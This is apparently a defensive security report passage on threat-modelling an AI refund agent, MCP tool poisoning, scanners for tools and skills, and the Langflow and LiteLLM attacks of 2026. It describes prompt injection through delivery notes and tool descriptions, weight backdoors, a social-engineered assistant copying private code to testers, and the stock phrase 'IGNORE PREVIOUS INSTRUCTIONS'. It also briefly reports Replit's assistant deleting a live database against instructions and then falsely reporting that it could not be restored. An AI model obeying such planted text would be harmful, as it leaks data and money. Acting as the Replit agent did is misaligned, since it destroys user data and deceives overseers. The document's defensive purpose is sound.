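| 4 | Policy store to model | Employee, or thief with an employee's password | False rule in the policy document on lost parcels | Wrong refunds to everyone who claims | Staff login; $200 limit |
| 5 | Tracking server to model | Intruder at the tracking firm | Changed tool description that requests full customer records | Steady leak of customer data | One review, when the retailer first connected the tool |
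| 6 | Tracking server to model | Dishonest customer | Instruction in a delivery note, which the unaltered tool passes on | False refund | $200 limit |
| 7 | Internet to agent server | Outside intruder | Known flaw in the agent framework | Control of the server, stolen keys | Weekly version check; patches |
| 8 | Software downloads to agent server | Intruder who has taken over a library | Malicious update | Control of the server, stolen keys | None until someone reports the update |
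| 9 | Model download to agent server | Publisher of the model | Backdoor in the weights | Refund whenever an email contains the trigger phrase | $200 limit |
| 10 | Model to order database | Outside intruder | Database commands in place of an order number | Bulk theft of order records | Database account that can only read |
| 11 | Agent server to payment service | Thief with the agent's key | Refund requests that bypass the model | False refunds with no email behind them | $200 limit |
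| 12 | Staff to agent settings | Dishonest employee | Altered standing instructions | Refunds to friends that look like the agent's mistakes | Staff login; $200 limit |

Threat 10 has happened in tests. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes chatbots whose order-number lookup accepted database commands and gave the company's testers records from the order system. This is SQL injection through a chatbot instead of a web form, and the established remedy still works.

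Threats 5 and 6 arrive through the same server but need different remedies. ATLAS distinguishes between a poisoned tool and a sound tool that returns poisoned data. If an intruder has changed the tracking tool, the retailer can disconnect it or change supplier. Changing supplier would not stop a malicious delivery note, because the new supplier's tool would return the same note.

Some threats lead to others. An intruder who controls the agent's server through threat 7 or 8 can take the payment key and move on to threat 11. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar chain, in which an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a support agent and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. One cause is that the system checks permissions only when it starts and keeps relying on that result. The retailer's payment service should therefore check permissions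 for every request as it arrives.

Strengthening the $200 limit would help in all six rows where it appears. A daily cap on total refunds would be cheap and would work whether the false request came from an email, a backdoor or a dishonest employee. It would not protect the customer data at stake in threats 2, 5 and 10. The allied agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and an agent with access to addresses and money does not seem to meet that standard. A cautious retailer would let the agent prepare refunds and have a clerk make the payments.

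### Private code copied with legitimate permissions

A 2026 test by Mandiant shows that an attacker can steal a company's code without exploiting a known software flaw. Help Net Security described the test, drawing on the September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). The target was a company's internal assistant, which managed its code repositories and the automated systems that build and release software. The testers told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token, a kind of password, for a repository they controlled on the code-hosting site GitHub. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the testers' account.

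GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, and the assistant had permission to read the code and upload to GitHub. A scanner that matches known flaws would have found nothing, because there was no outdated program, malicious file or forbidden address. The weakness came from a combination of settings that were each reasonable. The list approved all of GitHub, where anyone can open an account, and nothing checked whose account was receiving the code.

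To find the problem, a prompt scanner would have needed a fairly elaborate test with dummy repositories, an outside account and an evaluator that watched for uploads to that account. Someone would have had to think of the attack before writing the test. A threat model's diagram should place the trust boundary between the company's own GitHub account and all others. STRIDE's information disclosure category would then apply to the data flow that crosses the boundary.

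An analyst using the trifecta would have recognised the risk only by counting the testers' messages as untrusted. An owner who trusts every message in an internal chat window would have found just two of the three properties and let the assistant work alone. The case shows that the attack is possible, but not how many assistants it would work on, because Mandiant sells such tests and the account describes a single unnamed company.

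### How far to trust a threat model

Threat modelling depends on imagination, so it would help to know how often analysts miss threats, but researchers have published little about this for AI systems. The evaluation of ASTRIDE, a tool that automates threat modelling, illustrates how weak the evidence can be. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Several models that can read images each examine a diagram of the system and list threats, and a language model combines their lists into one threat model.

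Bandara and colleagues gave the image-reading models extra training using a set of about 1,200 diagrams, a sixth of which they kept for testing. A program had generated both the diagrams and the threats marked on them. One model's error was up to three times as high on diagrams outside the training set as on those in it. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had partly memorised its examples.

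Bandara and colleagues then compared the models' answers on example diagrams before and after the extra training. One model found one threat before the training and three after it. A longer list is not necessarily better, because a tool that reported every threat category for every component would produce the longest list. The researchers give no figures for precision or recall, so their conclusion that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy has little support.

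Human analysts can disagree badly about the same system. In its March report, Mandiant describes a company whose leaders asked their security team to guard against theft of the model and poisoning of its training data. The application called another company's model over the internet, so there was no model to steal or training data to poison. In its assessments, Mandiant found more ordinary flaws, such as chat histories stored in users' browsers, where a thief could read or alter them. These are examples from its consulting work, not a measurement of how often two analysts agree.

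The retailer could make its own rough estimate of how many threats it has missed by having two people model the agent separately. Suppose one finds nine threats and the other finds eight, with six in common, for 11 in total. If they worked independently and every threat was equally easy to notice, the estimated total would be 9 × 8 / 6 = 12, which leaves one undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. But analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number of missing threats is probably higher.

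Even a complete threat model goes out of date. Seven of the 53 agent projects in OWASP's survey release new versions at least daily, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. MITRE revised its ATLAS entry on poisoned tools on 31 July 2026 and added a sub-technique for malicious tool descriptions the same day. The retailer should review only the affected rows whenever it changes the model, a tool, a data source or a permission, and look through new ATLAS entries once a month. But the tracking firm in Threat 5 can change its tool without the retailer knowing, and a review that depends on the retailer's own change records would miss that change.

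### Whether STRIDE is still enough

All twelve threats fit into STRIDE's original categories. Threat 11 is spoofing and threat 12 is repudiation. Threats 4, 5, 8 and 9 are tampering, threats 2 and 10 are information disclosure, and threat 3 is denial of service. Threats 1, 6 and 7 are elevation of privilege, because an outsider gains powers that belong to the retailer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners likewise advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks.

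Many of the flaws that testers find in AI systems are old ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant recalls a financial company that had not encrypted the connection between its AI system and users' browsers. He has seen businesses worry about poisoned language models while forgetting the most basic controls. Teams should not let work on a new framework displace basic checks such as encryption.

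The case against STRIDE is that its categories may not bring a threat to mind, even if the threat fits one of them once someone has thought of it. An analyst in 2010 might have checked the delivery note in threat 6 only for excessive length and program code, because a sentence in plain English would have looked harmless. ASTRIDE's extra category would at least lead the analyst to consider prompt injection, but adding it mixes two kinds of label. STRIDE's categories mostly describe what an attack achieves, whereas prompt injection is a way of achieving it, so threat 1 would belong under both A and E.

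STRIDE also has no category that naturally fits harm without an attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, then falsely reported that the database could not be restored. According to Help Net Security, OWASP concludes that the permissions behind such an accident are the same ones an attacker would use through prompt injection. Narrower permissions would reduce both dangers, even if the threat model lists only one.

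For the retailer, STRIDE is probably enough if the staff also treat any text that reaches the model as a possible command to every tool the model can use. They can then use ATLAS to find attacks they have not thought of. The harder problem is that STRIDE's questions are framed for a yes or a no, but the retailer can accurately answer whether a customer can gain a clerk's powers only with a rate, such as 10 successes in 500 attempts during last night's scan.

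## Scanning agents' tools and skills, 2025 and 2026

The tracking firm's tool runs on someone else's machine, so the retailer cannot inspect its code. The retailer can read the server's description of the tool, but that text also goes to the model, and an intruder can use it to insert instructions for the model. Skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that add abilities to an agent, carry a similar risk. Scanners for tool servers and skills check for hostile text, unsafe code, excessive permissions and changes since the last scan.

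### How an agent learns about a tool

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. When the retailer's agent framework connects to the tracking server, it requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. The framework adds this to the model's input, and the model uses it to choose a tool and write the request.

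An intruder at the tracking firm could change the tool's description to say that carriers now require the customer's name, address and past orders with every query. The model has no reliable way to tell that this rule is false, so it may look up the details and send them. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. It can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the description can contain instructions about other tools.

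In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often tool poisoning attacks succeed. They connected agents to one harmless server and one malicious server, planted a secret in a shared folder and gave the agents ordinary tasks. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks and one setup with no framework. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 trials that produced a result, counting any tool call that followed the attacker's instructions as a success. The secret reached the researchers' collection server in only 255 trials (2.8%), partly because many of the malicious server's tools recorded the request without sending anything.

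The choice of model affected attack success far more than the choice of framework. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 framework setups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the frameworks checked the content of the descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, mainly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of the attacks. Among models that the retailer could download, the rate was 4.1% for Gemma 3 27B and 44.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The attacks were fixed, so even a model with a low rate could fail against an attacker who adapts.

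### What the scanners check

Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner for tool descriptions, which looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from harmless public servers (7.2%). Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that recommended a related tool. The scanner missed commands phrased as policy, commands written in another language, and attacks that arrived in a tool's results. The false rule about carriers reads like policy, so this scanner would probably miss it.

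A description can also change after the retailer has approved it. Researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. A scanner can store a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) at approval and compare it with the current text's hash on every connection. This detects a change however the intruder words it, but cannot tell a hostile change from a harmless one, so somebody has to read the new text.

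There may be many changes to read. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. It found that 40.6% had at some point changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, and 4.2% had moved their network address to a different host under the same name. Most of these changes are probably routine maintenance, and Kraishan does not show that any were hostile. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so the retailer has to collect them directly from the tracking server.

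It is also unclear who should do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the missing checks to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the application using the tools should review tool calls. LangChain replied that its framework should pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, describes tool servers as trusted. Trusting a server is reasonable if the retailer runs it, but not if an outside firm does. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern across the wider field, where most defences concentrate on the tools and leave gaps in the host application, the network connection and the supply chain.

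An ordinary version check can find known flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities with CVE numbers as of February 2026, mostly familiar types such as command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run operating-system commands. Unknown flaws are harder to find, though a scanner can search the source code for dangerous patterns if it is available. When Kraishan checked a sample of a pattern scanner's findings by hand, 39 of 42 warnings about unpinned or unverified dependencies were correct, but only 7 of 42 warnings about command injection were. A pattern can show that a program runs commands, but not whether an outsider controls the input to those commands.

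Permissions are hard to judge for a similar reason. Only 10 of the 42 warnings about excessive permissions in Kraishan's sample were correct. A mail tool needs permission to send mail, so a scanner needs information about the tool's purpose, which the retailer's threat model supplies. Without it, the scanner will either flag every mail tool or miss one that sends customer records to a stranger.

No single product does all of this. *MCP-38* (2026) sorts threats to MCP systems into 38 categories and finds that none of the five security tools it reviews covers more than four of them. That number depends on how finely the paper divides the threats, but a retailer that buys one scanner should still expect large gaps.

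### Testing live tool servers

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested tool servers on the public internet. Candidate addresses came from 11 sources, including code-sharing sites, MCP directories, internet-scanning services and the public logs of website security certificates. A program sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and kept those that answered correctly. Four rounds in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers. In May, one scanning service had estimated that there were more than 21,000.

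Only 414 of the 640 went through the full set of tests. The others refused the test messages, gave malformed replies or had gone offline. Padilla's tool, Corvus, has 34 test modules. Thirteen read what a server publishes about itself, and 21 interact with it, for example by calling a tool with an input designed to trigger a flaw. Padilla left out denial-of-service tests to avoid disrupting the servers.

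| Problem reported by Corvus | Servers | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth login | 380 | 91.8% |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command injection | 38 | 9.2% |
| Server can be made to fetch forbidden addresses | 29 | 7.0% |
| Prompt injection through tool results | 22 | 5.3% |
| Exposed access tokens | 18 | 4.3% |

The first row looks worse than it is because OAuth is only one standard for controlling access, and a server without it may still require a key or a fixed password. Padilla counted servers with no access control at all in only one round, and found 106 out of 464, or 23%. The other rows are automated results, and Padilla had not yet measured how often Corvus is wrong.

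The most reliable result is the 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla confirmed by hand and reported to the servers' maintainers. At most 16% of the tested servers had a confirmed flaw, since some may have had more than one. One was an SQL injection flaw in a document search. Padilla sent a condition that is always true and got a much larger reply than usual, which showed that the input had changed the query. Other evidence was less direct. Padilla concluded that another server could reach a cloud service holding access keys because it took 11.9 seconds to respond when given that service's address, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but not that an attacker could have obtained the keys.

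Padilla also counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without asking for a password. The count is based on the tools' names, descriptions and listed inputs, so it doesn't show what the tools would do if called.

Scan results for these servers also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were missing three days later. Corvus checks for rug pulls by requesting the tool list twice within a single session, typically 30 seconds apart, so it would miss a change that an intruder made to the tracking tool a month later.

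### Scanning skills with and without a language model

Skills are easier to scan than remote tools because a scanner can read the whole package. In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) compared their scanner of that name with three others on 345 skills with known malicious additions. They generated 180 of these with their own software and took the other 165 from an existing benchmark, Skill-Inject. A scanner got credit only for identifying the malicious addition, not for flagging something else in the skill. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the language model and with no language model. Costs are the total bills divided by the number of skills.

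| Scanner | Model | Found, generated set | Found, Skill-Inject | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer | Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 6.7 and 9.5 cents |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 13.5 and 14.2 cents |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Sonnet 5 | 93.9% | 78.8–79.4% | 7.0 and 5.2 cents |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Sonnet 5 | 53.9–93.9% | 47.3–85.5% | 16.8 and 13.9 cents |
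| NVIDIA SkillSpector | None | 25.0–26.1% | 29.7–31.5% | No model cost |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | None | 2.2% | 0.6% | No model cost |

Cisco's scanner depended heavily on its language model. Without it, the scanner found only one malicious addition in the Skill-Inject set, and only because that addition contained the stock phrase "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) similarly found that, at fixed settings, Cisco's local scanner and SkillSpector raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the malicious skills from sources held back for testing.

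The strict scoring also matters because a scanner can flag a skill without finding the malicious addition. With Sonnet 5, Cisco's scanner flagged every skill in the Skill-Inject set but identified the addition in only about 79% of them. The other warnings would have sent a reviewer to the wrong part of the skill.

SkillSecurer led SkillSpector by three skills out of 345, too few to show which is better. Mecca and colleagues picked Sonnet 5 for its performance on the Skill-Inject set, and built the generated set from skills that SkillSecurer had already passed as clean. SkillSecurer's own verifier scored its results, while another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether the other scanners' findings matched the malicious additions. Manual reviewers agreed with the automated judgement in 52 of 64 cases (81%). Ten of the 12 disagreements involved AI-Infra-Guard, whose reports are often too vague to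 match to a particular line. Its wide ranges therefore reflect uncertainty about the scoring as well as the scanner.

Every skill in the comparison contained an attack, so the detection rates don't measure false alarms. Mecca and colleagues tested SkillSecurer separately on 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal. It flagged 45 of them (35%), with 87 findings in total. A majority of reviewers confirmed 74 of the findings as real weaknesses, such as unsafe handling of passwords, but none looked malicious. SkillSecurer also flagged 17.6% of 954 popular skills from the public directory skills.sh, and reviewers confirmed 84 of the 100 findings they checked.

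Deliberately malicious skills are much rarer. Mecca and colleagues cite two studies that counted them. An audit by the security firm Snyk confirmed 76 among 3,984 skills (1.9%) from skills.sh and ClawHub, a directory of skills for OpenClaw, and a larger study confirmed 157 among 98,380 (0.16%). At the lower rate, a scanner that caught every malicious skill but also flagged 35% of the rest would raise more than 200 other alerts for each malicious skill. Someone would have to sort through those alerts, although many would identify something worth fixing.

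The scan costs under 10 cents a skill, far less than that person's time. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, cut SkillSecurer's cost on the generated set to about 0.6 cents per skill, but the share of malicious additions it found fell to 91.7%. A business that installs a few dozen skills has little reason to accept the lower detection rate for such a small saving.

### When a scanner alert carries no information

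King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested another Cisco product, which scans tool servers. They altered real tool servers as an attacker might and had agents use them. They logged the agents' messages and the requests each program made to the kernel (the core of the operating system), such as to open a file or a network connection. The comparison covered 1,871 sessions, and an attack took effect in 731 of them.

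Cisco's scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with a successful attack and 16.3% of the others. An alert is informative only if attacks set it off more often than other activity does, and the ratio here is:

15.9 / 16.3 ≈ 0.98

A ratio of 1 would mean that the alert carries no information. Attacks succeeded in 731 of the 1,871 sessions (39.1%) and in about 38.4% of the flagged sessions, so an alert should barely change an analyst's estimate of the chance that an attack succeeded.

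The 1,140 sessions behind the 16.3% include some in which the server had been altered but the attack never took effect, for example because the agent ignored it. If the scanner correctly flagged an altered description in such a session, King and colleagues still counted the alert as false. The 16.3% is therefore not quite a false-alarm rate for clean servers. It shows that the scanner could not predict which attacks would work, but the scanner may be somewhat better at recognising altered servers.

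King and colleagues also ran the scanner in offline mode, which only compares descriptions and input formats with stored text patterns. It leaves out the product's language-model analysis and its connection to an outside service. A language model would probably recognise more of the reworded attacks, as it did for skills. However, *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that when Cisco's scanner used a model as a judge, it labelled harmless tools unsafe because their descriptions mentioned powerful functions.

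Of the 82 malicious alterations, 52 changed what the server did but not its description, so even a perfect check of the descriptions would have missed them.

The researchers tried the opposite approach with Falco, an open-source program that applies detection rules to activity on Linux machines. Its default rules triggered at least one alert in every session, harmless or not. The rules are designed for conventional servers, which rarely open a command shell, read account files or write hidden temporary files. The agent in these tests did all three in its normal work.

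This result does not show how Falco would perform with rules adapted to an agent. One existing rule, for connections to unusual network ports, fired in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of benign ones. Another fired only during attacks, but it matched the reserved test addresses that the researchers used in place of an attacker's server, so it would not detect connections to a real one. King and colleagues also translated the rules to work on their own logs and left out those that needed other data.

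A detector trained on the recorded sessions did much better. Using both the kernel records and the agents' messages, it caught 92.2% of successful attacks and flagged 3.8% of the other sessions, a ratio of about 24. It had an advantage over Cisco's scanner because it had trained on other examples of the same kinds of attack.

### Finding out what a tool does when called

MCP does not ensure that a tool's description matches its code. In September 2025, an update to postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, made it secretly copy every message to an outside address. The tool still sent email as described, so a scan of its description would have found nothing wrong. The retailer also cannot read the code of a remote server like the tracking firm's. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) works from descriptions alone and produces a list of possible attacks to test once someone has access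 to the server.

Running a tool gives evidence that its description cannot. In one of King and colleagues' attacks, the server read a password file and secretly copied the contents into a log. Detectors given only the tool list and the agent's messages averaged 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the kernel records, they averaged 0.98. For an attack hidden in a reference document, detectors scored 0.91 with the messages and 0.70 with the kernel records. That attack changed what the agent wrote but left little trace in the operating system, so a test should record both messages and kernel activity.

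Testing can also separate real flaws from code that only looks suspicious. VIPER-MCP traces how outside input moves through a server's code, then runs the server to see whether an exploit works. On its developers' own test sets, it raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of flaws, while Cisco's scanner and one other each missed more than 60%.

Whether an attack works depends on the model as well as the tool. Mecca and colleagues attacked five of the popular skills that SkillSecurer had flagged, testing each with six models. The attacks worked in 13 of the 30 combinations. None worked with Claude Sonnet 5, but four of the five worked with Kimi K3. Some models described an attack as suspicious and carried it out anyway. The retailer should therefore repeat the tests whenever it changes its model, even if every tool and skill stays the same.

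Testing can itself cause harm. Calling a refund tool may pay out real money, and running a malicious skill can execute harmful code, so testers should do both on an isolated machine with dummy accounts. Tests on other people's servers can expose private records or interrupt a service. Padilla kept no data from the database search, but the test still made a stranger's server return documents nobody had asked for. The retailer should get the tracking firm's permission before running a similar test.

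As with model files, a clean test is limited evidence that a tool is safe, because a malicious tool can behave harmlessly until it receives a real customer's name. Testing also cannot show the retailer what happens to its data inside the tracking firm.

The retailer can still see what its own agent sends. It could add an invented customer to a test copy of the order database, with an address that appears nowhere else, and have the agent look up that customer's parcel every night. If the address turns up in a query to the tracking firm, the agent is disclosing data it should not, even if the tool's new description passed every scan.

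## Two attacks on AI software in March 2026

Researchers staged most of the attacks on tools and skills described so far. In March 2026, real attackers targeted Langflow and LiteLLM, two open-source programs that developers use to build AI systems. One attack exploited a flaw in ordinary server code, the other began with a compromised vulnerability scanner, and neither involved tricking a model.

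### How Langflow ran strangers' code

Langflow lets people build agents by connecting boxes on a screen. The result is called a flow, and its boxes can contain Python code. An owner can make a flow public so that anyone with the link can run it without logging in, for example as a chatbot on a website.

When a visitor ran a public flow, the server should have loaded the owner's stored version. But the visitor could send a different flow in an optional field of the request, and the server ran any code in it. According to *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), the copy of the advisory in the public database OSV, an attacker needed only a public flow's identifier, which appears in shared links. Under Langflow's default settings, an attacker without an identifier could create a public flow, because the server gave every visitor administrator access.

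The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, is similar to one from 2025 that also let strangers run code. Langflow's developers had fixed the earlier flaw by requiring a login, but the researcher who found the new one explains on HackerNoon that a login requirement would have broken public flows. The developers had to remove the optional field instead.

### Twenty hours from advisory to attack

The security firm Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the advisory and recorded what happened to them. The sequence below combines Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database record (NVD, 2026), a test by Engelberg and Ouzan (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, 2026) and Langflow's release announcement (2026).

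| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March, 20:05 | The advisory appears on GitHub |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attack on a decoy |
| 18 March, 16:05 to 16:39 | Three more addresses send the same code, probably for the same attacker |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker starts copying a decoy's environment variables, where Langflow servers usually keep keys and passwords |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV list |
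| 26 March | Engelberg and Ouzan show that the supposedly fixed version is still vulnerable |
| 8 April | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |
| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9 |

The first attackers used a vulnerability scanner, and their requests carried the name of nuclei, which is open source. Nuclei's public collection had no check for this flaw, so someone had probably written one privately. Other attackers used their own scripts to look through files, and one tried to install a second program from a server prepared in advance. Sysdig recorded six source addresses in 48 hours, which may have belonged to fewer than six attackers.

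The 20-hour figure applies to Sysdig's decoys. Attacks elsewhere may have started earlier, and many real servers were probably hit later or not at all.

The advisory included the commands for a complete attack, so an attacker could copy them. Sysdig stresses that no public exploit code existed when the attacks began, but this is true only in the sense that nobody had posted a separate program. The advisory also listed no fixed version, so attackers had working instructions almost four weeks before Langflow announced a release that blocked the attack.

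### Which version fixed the flaw

The first fixed version of Langflow was 1.9.0, as the project's advisory stated. NVD and GitHub's advisory database initially listed 1.8.2 as safe, and that version's release notes mentioned a fix. Engelberg and Ouzan of JFrog tried a public exploit on 1.8.2, and it worked. Langflow's developers then confirmed that 1.9.0 was the first fixed version, and NVD now lists it as such. A later record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), also lists versions 1.8.3 and 1.8.4 as vulnerable.

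So for a while, a scanner that compared version numbers could have marked a server as safe when attackers could still enter it. Some records later had the opposite error. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a page from the database that GitLab's scanner uses, still listed no solution on 17 May, more than a month after the release. A test attack like the one Nessus used would have avoided both errors.

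Users who upgraded to Langflow 1.9.0 soon needed to upgrade again. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), a June record, describes another way to run code through the same public route. The developers fixed this flaw in 1.9.2. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists further flaws in versions up to 1.10.3, including one that lets an attacker run code without logging in.

### The chance that a scan runs in time

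Suppose the retailer's agent framework is Langflow. The retailer checks its software versions once a week, and the advisory could appear at any point in that week. If attackers arrive after w hours and the scanner receives the new entry after a delay of d hours, the chance that a scan finds the flaw first is:

P = (w − d) / scan interval, up to a maximum of 1

With w = 20 and no delay, a weekly scan has a chance of 20/168, or 12%. The table also shows the effect of an eight-hour delay.

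| Scan interval | No delay | Eight-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 12% | 7% |
| Daily | 83% | 50% |
| Every 12 hours | 100% | 100% |

Real delays can be much longer. NVD received the record for the flaw on 20 March, more than two days after the advisory, so a scanner that relied on NVD alone could not have found it in time, however often it ran. The KEV entry came a week after the first attack.

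With an up-to-date inventory of installed software, staff can search for Langflow as soon as they read the advisory instead of waiting for the next scan, but they still have to read it promptly. The advisory appeared just after 4 p.m. New York time, and the first attack came just after noon the next day. A team there working from nine to five would have had about four office hours between the two.

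Even if the retailer had found the flaw, it could not have installed a stable fixed version, because none existed. On 26 March, Engelberg and Ouzan were advising users to switch to a nightly build, an unfinished version that developers release for testing. The retailer could instead have switched off the server or blocked outside access to it.

The federal deadline had the same problem, falling three weeks after the first attack but five days before Langflow announced version 1.9. Under the stricter directive CISA issued in June, an exposed Langflow server would probably have qualified for the three-day deadline, which would have been enough time to disconnect the server but not to install a finished update.

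### What a threat model could have added to the Langflow case

A threat model would probably not have predicted the optional field. But threat 7 in the retailer's model is already an intruder who exploits the agent framework and steals keys, and the defence listed there is a weekly version check and patches. The retailer could have noticed that nobody outside needs to reach the server, because customers contact the support agent by email. A firewall that blocked outside connections would have stopped these attacks even if the server was unpatched and nobody knew about the flaw.

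A business with a public chatbot could not have blocked public access, but it could have put the public flow on a separate server that held only the keys the chatbot needed. Sysdig notes that Langflow servers commonly hold keys for model suppliers, cloud accounts and databases, so an intruder on one server can often reach others.

The 2025 Langflow flaw, which entered the KEV list in May of that year, had shown that outsiders would try to get code to the part of the program that runs it. With a threat model, Langflow's developers could have marked that part as a trust boundary and checked every route to it, including public flows. Version 1.9 gave administrators a setting to block custom code, which would suit a retailer whose flows don't need any.

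### From a poisoned scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many suppliers in the same way. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Machines that run it often hold valuable keys, since each supplier requires one.

LiteLLM's developers scanned their software for vulnerabilities with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, identify three weaknesses in this setup. Trivy ran in the same environment as every other step of the build. That environment contained long-lasting keys for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. The build also did not pin Trivy to one approved version, so it could pick up a new release that nobody had reviewed. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a poisoned copy of Trivy read the publishing keys during a scan.

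Aqua Security (2026), Akamai, Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) together give this sequence:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploit a wrong setting in Trivy's build system and steal a powerful access token |
| 1 March | The Trivy team discloses the theft |
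| 19 March | Attackers use stolen credentials to publish a poisoned Trivy, version 0.69.4, and two poisoned add-ons |
| 23 March | Attackers poison KICS, a security scanner from the firm Checkmarx |
| 24 March, 10:39 | Attackers publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI |
| 24 March, 10:52 | They publish LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
| 24 March, 11:48 | Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch posts a public warning on GitHub |
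| 24 March, about 12:44 | Automated accounts flood the warning with comments, and someone closes it from a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen account |
| 24 March, soon after 13:00 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, which stops new downloads |
| 24 March, 15:27 | PyPI lifts the quarantine after the removal of the poisoned versions |
| 27 March | Attackers publish poisoned versions of another package, telnyx |
| 30 March | LiteLLM releases a clean version, 1.83.0 |

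The Trivy team had changed its keys on 1 March, according to TechNadu, but the attackers still had working credentials on 19 March. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the wider campaign also spread through npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. In late March, LiteLLM said it believed there was a link to Trivy, and PyPI's report of 2 April treats that link as established.

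Both poisoned versions of LiteLLM collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The second was worse because it included a file that ran every time Python started, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. The malware was exposed by a mistake that made it keep starting new processes until the host machine crashed. Trend Micro argues that a better-written version would have gone unnoticed. FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report the package to PyPI.

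### How long the poisoned versions stayed up

LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and a follow-up analysis by FutureSearch puts it at 46. The times in an NHS Digital alert amount to three hours. PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is the most reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The shorter figures also conflict with other records. FutureSearch dates the quarantine to 11:25, but PyPI received its first report just before noon at the earliest, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

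The difference matters to anyone who installed LiteLLM at 12:30 and relied on the shorter estimate. LiteLLM is more cautious in its instructions than in its estimate, and tells users to check any installation made before 16:00 that day.

The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted over 119,000 during the whole exposure. Neither number shows how many victims there were, since an automated build can download the same package many times a day. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, but this figure comes from a model-written summary that does not explain the count.

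PyPI's download count is more useful as a measure of how many users install whatever is newest. It averages about 780 downloads a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM in a normal week. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the latest version automatically. Installations pinned to an earlier version were not affected, including LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything required to run it.

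### What a scan could have caught in the LiteLLM case

Checking package versions against published advisories would have found nothing that morning, because the poisoned releases were new and no advisory listed them. Scanning the package's contents was more likely to detect the malware. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the firm's automated tools blocked both versions within seconds. Sonatype sells those tools and doesn't say there how often they block harmless packages, but the malware was at least detectable without a crash.

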